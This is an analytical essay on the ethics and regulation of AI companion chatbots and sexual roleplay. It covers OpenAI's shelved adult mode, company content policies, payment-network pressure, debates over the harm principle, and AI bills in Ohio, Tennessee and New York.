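Control can also make a company responsible for what its chatbot does. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues compare talking to a chatbot with reading novels and playing video games, as ways of engaging with a fictional character. The title alludes to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero shoots himself and whose readers were said to have copied him. Goethe could not alter the published book for a reader who was too strongly affected by it, but a chatbot company keeps some control over its product after release and can monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the company is morally responsible when use of the chatbot leads to harm, even though it can't perfectly control the output.

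A provider can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Suppose it notices that a user is in despair, refers him to a crisis line and stops the roleplay, but he kills himself anyway. The provider should explain what it did, but if its precautions were reasonable, it may not have wronged him, in which case it did not harm him in Feinberg's sense. A provider that saw the same messages and let the companion encourage his suicide would be much more to blame.

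The argument also seems to favor companies that can't read their users' chats, since they have less chance to prevent harm. One answer is that a company must defend its choice not to look. It might have a good defense, because many adults would accept some extra risk in return for knowing that no one is reading their sexual conversations.

A provider's responsibility for harm can conflict with respect for the user's relationship with a companion. Under Lange's duties, the provider should change companions slowly, but a suicidal user may need the companion to behave differently at once. The provider can reduce the conflict by intervening in the dangerous conversation and leaving the companion's personality alone. But it is simpler for a cautious company to offer less, because people will blame it for a death linked to an intimate feature, while hardly anyone will blame it for comfort that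 a lonely person never received.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI loosened its rules before it announced an adult mode. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that in February 2025 the company revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, so that only sexual content involving minors was "prohibited". Written erotica became acceptable in appropriate contexts, and OpenAI called the change a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Nolan. But in August the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which could increase growth but conflict with its long-term goals.

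Two months later, Altman announced that verified adults could get erotica from ChatGPT in December. When critics objected, he answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He compared the plan to film ratings and said the company would still refuse content that harms others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. This is close to the harm principle combined with soft paternalism. Mill went further and denied that even a majority has the authority to police private morals.

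The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out. He also thought erotic chats might harm young adults, saying, "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be." The plan was narrower than some of the criticism suggested. It would have allowed erotic text but not explicit images, audio or video, according to Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*.

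OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. Its council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, The Decoder reports. A January meeting between executives and the council became heated, according to PoweredbyAI's *OpenAI abandons yet another side quest* (2026), and one adviser warned that the company might be creating a "sexy suicide coach". In late March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several kinds of objection to it.

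| Objection | Kind of reason | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic chats might create unhealthy attachments or endanger suicidal users | Harm to users | Studies of adult users, and better crisis safeguards |
| Minors might get in | Harm to minors | More accurate age checks |
| Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality | Technical difficulty | Better filters, or a decision to allow more |
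| The feature did not seem to serve the company's mission | Possibly moral | An argument about what the mission includes |
| It had a "relatively small upside" and could damage the company's reputation | Business | More demand or less stigma |

The Decoder puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so the 12 percent error rate mentioned earlier could have let 12 million of them reach the adult version.

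The technical objection depends partly on a judgement about which content to exclude. The Next Web calls incest and bestiality "illegal scenarios", but in the United States a written story about either is generally legal unless it is obscene. OpenAI had reasons to exclude such scenes anyway, and engineers found them difficult to filter out, but a company with looser standards would have had less to filter.

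None of these accounts describes anyone inside OpenAI as believing that sexual roleplay is wrong in itself. The employees who asked how it fitted a mission to benefit humanity may have believed that, or they may have thought only that the company had better things to do.

The business reasons may have been enough on their own. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and was shifting from what it called "side quests" to products for companies, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. Investors had also seen xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, get into trouble when people used its chatbot, Grok, to make fake images of people undressed, some of them minors.

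OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) notes that hard data on these effects is lacking. Under the harm principle, anyone who would coerce others has to justify it, so missing evidence counts against a legislature that wants a ban. A company can reasonably require evidence that its own product is safe before launching it. So someone could support OpenAI's delay and still oppose a law that imposed the same delay on everybody.

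OpenAI could do this research by inviting verified adults to apply for the feature, admitting half by lottery, and comparing the two groups after six months on loneliness, dependence and time with other people. The advisers might object to exposing anyone to the risk, but a small trial with crisis safeguards would expose far fewer people than a launch. If the trial found no harm and OpenAI still kept erotic chats off, business or moral reasons would probably explain the decision.

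By September 2026, OpenAI had neither set a new launch date nor cancelled the project, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual content.

### Written rules on sexual content

OpenAI's current rules for users are more permissive than that refusal suggests. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not ban consensual sexual content between adults. A user who asks ChatGPT for a love scene breaks no listed rule, but the model may decline to write it. Anthropic bans such requests outright, and so does Google, in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* and its broader *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

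| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay with a fictional adult | No listed ban | Banned, including "erotic chats" | Banned as "pornography or erotic content" |
| Sexual imitation of a real person without consent | Banned if it is "non-consensual intimate content" | Banned with all explicit content | Banned with all explicit content |
| Assault fantasy between fictional adults | "Sexual violence" banned, with no mention of fiction | Banned with all explicit content | Depictions of rape banned |
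| Character presented as a child | Banned | Banned, even in fiction | Banned |
| General reason given | "Everyone has a right to safety and security" | Preventing "real-world harm" | Avoiding "real-world harm or offense" |

None of the three lists a ban on nonsexual romance, so case 2 is within the rules unless it becomes explicit.

Anthropic lists its ban on sexually explicit content separately from its rules on psychological harm and children's safety. It gives no specific reason for the ban, only the general aim of the whole policy. A private scene between a competent adult and a fictional character has no obvious real-world victim, so Anthropic needs to explain more fully how that aim justifies the ban. Anthropic also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", which could cover some roleplay even without the ban on explicit content.

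Google's mention of offence makes sense for a chatbot that turns explicit without being asked, but not for a scene the user requested. Google also bans content made for "pornography or sexual gratification", with exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. The same paragraph could therefore be acceptable in a novel and forbidden in a roleplay, even if only one person ever read it. An earlier version of the policy named "sexual chatbots" as an example of banned content (Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*).

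In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its general aims are to prevent serious harm to users or others and to keep its "license to operate". The second aim leaves room for legal and commercial caution. OpenAI says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. It adds that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. A default that users can change suits this approach better than a fixed refusal, provided the company can tell who is an adult.

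xAI has gone furthest towards offering sexual companions. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that Grok's companion characters took part in uncensored erotic roleplay, rewarded continued use with special clothing, and sent notifications to continue sexual scenes. xAI's policy prohibits the sexualisation of children, but Grok apparently broke that rule when it generated images of minors in minimal clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). A liberal could accept the erotic roleplay for adults and still object to the notifications, which put pressure on people who had stopped.

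Meta's rules are harder for outsiders to judge. In 2025, Reuters obtained an internal document that had allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that the company prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the updated document, so users can't read the rules or assess the reasons for them (Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*).

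The two best-known companion services have both tightened their rules on users who were already attached. Character.AI bars pornographic content for adults as well as minors. Lange writes that it strengthened its filters without notice in 2023 and 2024, and that characters began to refuse subjects they had previously discussed. Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay, then restored it only for existing users. That decision makes sense on Lange's view, because only those users had been led to rely on the feature.

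### App stores and payment firms

A small provider that wants to allow sexual roleplay still depends on app stores and card networks, which have their own rules. Apple's App Store guidelines prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material, and Google Play prohibits apps intended to be sexually gratifying. A provider can avoid both stores by running its service in a web browser, though it will lose customers who look for apps only in the stores. If it charges for subscriptions, the card networks are much harder to avoid.

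To take card payments, a shop uses a payment processor, the processor works with a bank, and the bank must follow the rules of a network such as Visa or Mastercard. Each can refuse business that might get it into trouble with the next company in the chain.

In July 2025, pressure over payments led two online game shops, Steam and itch.io, to restrict adult content. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving both shops because they sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Within days, Valve, which owns Steam, removed many adult games and banned content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io hid all its adult works from search while it reviewed them, and said it had not had time to warn their creators.

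Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had communicated only with the intermediaries, which had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. The rule can cover lawful products, because it includes anything Mastercard considers patently offensive and lacking serious artistic value. This standard resembles part of the American obscenity test, but a company applies it without a trial or jury.

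At the end of July, itch.io began restoring free adult works to its search results while paid ones stayed hidden. The free works required no payment processing, but they were not obviously less harmful. A companion provider could likewise find that it may offer sexual roleplay for free but not sell it, which would favour companies that earn money from users' data or attention.

Payment firms have reasons for caution when real people appear in sexual material. In 2022, an American judge let a woman pursue claims against Visa for processing payments for the owner of Pornhub, which had carried a video of her made when she was 13. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites check the age and identity of everyone shown and review material before publication. These rules protect possible victims, but they are poorly suited to text companions, because a fictional character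 has no identity to check and the chatbot writes each reply during the conversation.

The argument that customers can leave is weakest when banks and card networks influence the rules. Users who dislike one chatbot's rules can try another, but they do not choose the provider's bank, and two networks handle most card payments in many countries. Campaigners who want to end a kind of roleplay do not need to persuade its users or the companies that offer it if they can make banks or card networks worry about handling the payments.

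Collective Shout used persuasion, which Mill allowed, and a private group has no power to fine anyone. Officials are in a different position. In 2015, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, pressed Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements, and both did. A federal appeals court ordered him to stop, holding that he could not use threats against the card companies to suppress speech he had no authority to suppress directly.

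## Moral objections stated as claims of harm

Companies and legislators seldom say they restrict sexual roleplay because it is wrong. Anthropic and Google say they want to prevent "real-world harm", and the sponsor of Michigan's bill on public morals also defended it as a way to protect children. Bernard Harcourt noticed that Americans arguing about vice in the 1990s also relied on claims of harm, and concluded that the harm principle therefore ruled out very few restrictions.

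### Harcourt on the collapse of the harm principle

In the 1960s, Hart argued that private sex between adults harmed nobody, while Devlin argued that society could act against it because it was immoral. Harcourt found that by the 1990s supporters of restriction had mostly stopped talking about morals. When fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted in 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores, Mayor Richard Daley said that people were voting for home values, church, children and seniors, and denied that this was an attempt to "impose prohibition". Officials cited AIDS when New York and San Francisco moved to close gay bathhouses in the 1980s.

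This is a problem for liberals because the harm principle is a threshold. It rules out restricting conduct that harms nobody else, but it doesn't determine which harmful conduct a legislature should prohibit. If people can make a serious claim of harm about almost everything they disapprove of, almost everything crosses the threshold. The debate is then about how large each harm is and whether a restriction would do more damage than it prevents, and Harcourt points out that the principle can't settle those questions.

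Harcourt doubts that checking these claims more strictly would be enough, because most human activities do some harm to somebody. He calls such checking "policing the facts", and allows that his own earlier work, on the theory that petty disorder leads to serious crime, could count as an example. In his view, Mill, Hart and Feinberg kept the harm principle within limits only by relying on other values. Mill cared about people developing their abilities, Hart about suffering, and Feinberg about equal respect and treating like cases alike.

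Harcourt's evidence is about the arguments people make, and he doesn't claim that these explain why legislators vote as they do. A politician can call anything harmful, but the harm principle still rules out restrictions when the claim of harm fails, and nobody has shown that case 1 harms other people. Harcourt's thesis fits case 3 better. A ban on imitating real people would protect a woman from her former boyfriend but take away a widower's AI recreation of his wife, and the harm principle provides no way to weigh her protection against his loss.

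He also thought the collapse might do some good. People who accept that there are harms on both sides have to count the harm a ban does to the people it restricts, and they may look for narrower remedies.

### Does calling something harm already take a moral judgement?

The American legal scholar Steven D. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, goes further, calling the principle an "empty vessel" into which advocates can pour whatever values they favour. He would like public debate to do without it. The reasoning, according to a Commonweal review of a later book by Smith, is that we need a baseline for what counts as harm before we can say that something harms a person, and the principle does not supply one.

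Suppose a man who enjoys his AI girlfriend persuades his brother to try one. A priest may say that the man has damaged his brother's most important interest, his soul. A liberal who leaves this damage out when weighing harms has already judged that it isn't one.

Feinberg's definition doesn't avoid the problem, because it counts a setback as harm only if it wrongs somebody. According to Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Joseph Raz holds that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about rights and duties. If he is right, we can't use the principle to work out what rights people have. Holtug (2002) considered versions of the principle with and without this moral content and found none of them plausible. If any bad effect counts as harm, for example, the principle protects too little liberty.

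Anna Folland replies that the harm principle can be plausible without a complete, problem-free theory of harm. This seems right for most purposes, since people who disagree about souls can still agree that a broken arm and a stolen wage are harms.

Liberals can also admit that they are making a moral judgement but distinguish it from the one moralists make. A liberal has to decide what people owe one another, such as whether a man may use his former girlfriend's photographs without asking her. A moralist also judges whether someone's way of life is good. A Catholic who thinks AI romance is a poor imitation of marriage and an atheist who enjoys it can still agree on whether the man may use the photographs.

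This reply suits Feinberg better than Mill. Harcourt notes that Mill tied harm to the interests of "man as a progressive being" and accepted laws forbidding couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. Harcourt takes this to show that Mill's principle relied heavily on a view of human flourishing.

The reply doesn't end every dispute, either. MacKinnon's claim that pornography violates women's equality is a claim about rights, and liberals are divided on it. The philosopher John Gray, quoted in *One Very Simple Principle* (2009), argued more broadly that ideas of harm vary with moral outlook, so a principle that depends on them can't resolve disputes between people whose outlooks differ. His conclusion is too strong, since people with very different outlooks agree about theft and assault, but it describes the argument over pornography well.

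Some critics think liberals are dishonest about their own moralism. Law and Religion Forum's *On Mill's Influence on Constitutional Law* (2021) accuses Mill of a moralism that "steadfastly denies its moralism even as it imposes it". The complaint is fair against anyone who presents the harm principle as morally neutral, but not against Feinberg, who wrote that the concept of harm has "hidden normative dimensions".

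### Four questions to ask about a rule

Since the word "harm" can cover a judgement about rights or about ways of life, it helps to look at how a rule works as well as what its supporters call it. Four questions help to tell a rule based on harm from one based on disapproval:

1. Would its supporters keep it if research disproved the harm?
2. Does it treat non-sexual products with equal effects alike?
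3. Does it meet a stated standard of evidence?
4. Does it target the feature that does the damage?

The question about disproof reveals people's reasons for supporting a rule, but the rule can be justified even if those reasons are bad. A legislator who despises AI romance may vote for a suicide-prevention protocol, and the protocol may still save lives. The other three questions are about the rule itself.

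Alabama's ban on selling sex toys shows why equal treatment matters. A shop there could sell a neck massager with the same motor as a vibrator, so the law can't have been about the motor's effect on the body. Unequal treatment suggests a moral objection but doesn't prove one, because legislatures often deal with one problem at a time, and exceptions can come from lobbying, such as the lobbying by technology companies that McQue describes.

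A legislature need not require strong evidence when the possible harm is grave. But it should state its standard of evidence before it looks at the studies, and apply the same standard to other products with similar risks. Otherwise its members can accept a single survey as proof that a product they dislike is harmful, but demand a randomised trial before restricting one they enjoy.

A rule that targets a harmful feature leaves the rest of the product unrestricted. China's Interim Measures, for example, forbid providers to obstruct users who want to leave. The UK's plan to keep under-18s away from romantic companions instead targets a kind of relationship, so its supporters need to show that romance itself causes the harm.

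### Ohio's bill against marrying an AI

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would stop the state from recognising an AI as a spouse or domestic partner. Any attempt to marry one would be void. The bill sets no penalty for trying, so a woman could still hold a wedding ceremony with a chatbot and call it her husband.

Marriage is a small part of the bill, which would also declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", deny them legal personhood, and bar them from owning property or running companies. Owners or users would generally be responsible for harm that an AI causes, and developers could be liable for defects.

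The bill has made little progress. *House Bill 469* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2025) lists three committee hearings, all in October and November 2025, and the original text is still the current version. According to Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026), lawmakers are unlikely to pass any AI regulations before their December deadline, so the bill will probably lapse.

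Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, reports two reasons Claggett gave for the proposal. He wants courts to hold a human responsible when an AI does damage, and he believes that people, unlike machines, are made in the image of God. Evans also reports a practical reason for the marriage clause, which would keep an AI from making medical or financial decisions for a human spouse.

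Claggett would presumably keep the clause even if AI spouses made excellent medical decisions, since they still wouldn't be made in God's image. The bill also contains no standard of evidence. Claggett told Evans that he wanted to define what will "forever and always be non-sentient", a definition that would hold regardless of what researchers later found.

The bill does better on the other two questions. It treats romance no worse than business, because it bars an AI from a company's board as well as from marriage. It also targets legal status, which gives a spouse power over someone's medical care, and does not restrict private conversations. But denying AI systems personhood would probably be enough to keep them from using a spouse's powers, so the marriage clause is mainly symbolic.

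A liberal has little reason to oppose that message, because the clause doesn't ban any private conduct. Withholding a legal status can still be unjust, as it was when states refused to recognise same-sex marriages. But those refusals denied rights to two people who could each consent and take on a spouse's duties. A chatbot couldn't take on those duties, because it can't own property or be sued.

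Smith complains that advocates hide their values behind the word "harm", but Claggett did not hide his. In his later book, Smith linked this concealment to the pressure to keep religion out of public debate. In *Escaping the Cage of Secular Discourse*, the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff agreed that people are confused about harm but didn't see what the confusion had to do with excluding religion.

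### Tennessee's felony proposal becomes a study

As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1455 / Senate Bill 1493* (2026) was much harsher. It would have criminalized knowingly training an AI to do any of eight things. Some were plainly dangerous, such as encouraging suicide or homicide. Others included providing emotional support, acting as a companion, simulating a human being, and behaving in a way that would make someone feel they could become friends with it.

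Each offence would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. An aggrieved individual could also have sued for $150,000 without proving the amount of any loss. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) points out that the bill would have criminalised mainstream features of nearly every major chatbot.

The bill did not require prosecutors to show that emotional support from an AI had harmed anyone. A developer whose chatbot eased people's loneliness would have committed the same felony as one whose chatbot made it worse. We don't know how many supporters would still have backed the bill if AI companions had turned out to be harmless.

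The bill did not single out sex, since sexual content was not among the eight kinds of training, but it did single out machines. A writer could still have scripted a video game heroine whom players loved for years, while a developer who trained a chatbot to comfort people risked prison. The bill was also loosely drafted. Its definition of a chatbot excluded customer service bots, some game characters and some smart speakers, but the offence covered all artificial intelligence, so the exclusions might not have protected anyone.

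The eight items differ most in how well they target harm. One would have banned training an AI to encourage people to isolate themselves from family and friends, which is a recognisable harm. But the ban on emotional support would also have covered a chatbot that told a lonely man to ring his sister, even though that advice encourages contact with family.

The felony never became law. On 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced it with an advisory council, the House replaced the council with a study, and the Senate accepted the House's change, according to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026). The resulting law requires the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) to report by 31 January 2027. In the same session, the legislature barred chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, a narrow rule against deception.

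A study is a sensible response to missing evidence, but its design can favour one answer. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) defines the problem as chatbots sometimes encouraging emotional dependency and self-harm. The staff plan to interview developers, clinicians, teachers, lawyers and child safety advocates, but the list does not mention adults who use companions. The planned review of mental health research could find benefits. Still, these users would lose the most from a ban, and they could tell the commission things that a clinician might never hear.

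### New York's rule for minors

New York's ban on "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s is a harder test, because most liberals accept its aim. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it during her reelection campaign, as Levy notes, so political statements about it may not reveal anyone's real reasons. If research showed that chatbot friendships were good for teenagers, some supporters would probably drop the ban on simulated relationships. More of them would keep the ban on sexually explicit material, as they would a ban on pornography.

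The law treats sexual and non-sexual chatbots fairly evenly. Its limits on flattery and emotional appeals cover general assistants as well as AI girlfriends. New York also passed a separate law in 2024 against addictive social media feeds for minors. So disgust at AI romance probably doesn't explain the whole law.

New York's law takes less account of evidence, because it prohibits the listed features in every chatbot it covers, regardless of how a particular chatbot affects its users. California's risk assessments and audits can respond to evidence about a particular product, though they rely on companies to assess themselves honestly before an audit.

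Some of New York's restrictions are aimed closely at harm, such as the ban on encouraging secrecy or isolation. The limit on memory is much less precise. It may make a chatbot feel less like a friend, but, read literally, it also means that if a girl says on Monday that she isn't eating, the chatbot can't use that information when she returns on Wednesday. Anyone concerned only with harm would want an exception for that. Someone might accept the loss because they think a child shouldn't have a machine for a friend, but that reason goes beyond harm.

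### When "no proven harm" asks for too much

Liberals should also say whether they would accept a restriction if research proved the harm. A liberal who would oppose every limit on adult roleplay, whatever the studies found, is relying on the value of liberty and should say so instead of citing the lack of evidence.

"No proven harm" can mean that good studies looked for a harm and found none, or that nobody has looked. It is a fair reply to critics who could test their claim of harm but haven't. The experiments on AI companions' manipulative responses to users' goodbyes show that such tests are feasible, and critics who blame another feature could run a similar experiment.

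Some harms, however, might appear only after companions became widespread. Suppose men in general began to take a woman's refusal less seriously once half of all young men used companions. A researcher gives companions to 500 men, keeps 500 others from using them, and finds no difference a year later. She could get this result even if the fear were correct, because both groups would share the same friends, jokes and films. She could instead compare countries where companions spread at different speeds, but only after they had spread.

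A liberal who insists on proof in such a case is asking for evidence that can arrive only after the damage. This is the basis of the precautionary argument:

1. Widespread use of companions might do serious harm to other people.
2. Nobody can establish whether it does until use is widespread.
3. By then, the harm may be hard to undo.
4. So a legislature may restrict companions before anyone has proved the harm.

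The first premise is weak because of the word "might". People could have said the same about novels, telephones and dating apps. A legislature needs some reason to expect the harm, such as a plausible cause and early signs of it. Experiments provide some reason to expect harm from manipulative design, but the case against scenes between consenting adults is mostly conjecture, drawn from research on pornography with conflicting findings.

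The third premise holds for only some harms. A provider can remove a feature overnight, though its users may grieve. Attitudes that a generation has grown up with would take much longer to change.

A ban might also leave some suicidal users without a comfort they relied on, or remove an outlet that had prevented assaults. An opponent could therefore use the same argument against the ban, that it might do serious harm which nobody could establish until it had been in force for years. Precaution favours a restriction only if the harm it guards against is more likely, more serious or harder to reverse than the harm the restriction might cause. That is easier to argue in case 5 than in case 1.

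A complete ban is also flawed because it preserves the uncertainty that justified it. If no adult may use a companion for sexual roleplay, researchers can't learn what it does to people. The same problem would arise if every other developer followed OpenAI in shelving adult modes until there is more research.

Precaution is therefore a better argument for temporary and partial limits. A legislature could let adults use romantic companions but ban notifications that call them back to a sexual scene. It could fund a study of heavy users and have the ban expire after three years unless renewed. It could also state at the start which results would count as a reason to renew it. Supporters who refused to name any would be asking for a permanent rule, and would have to defend it on grounds other than uncertainty.
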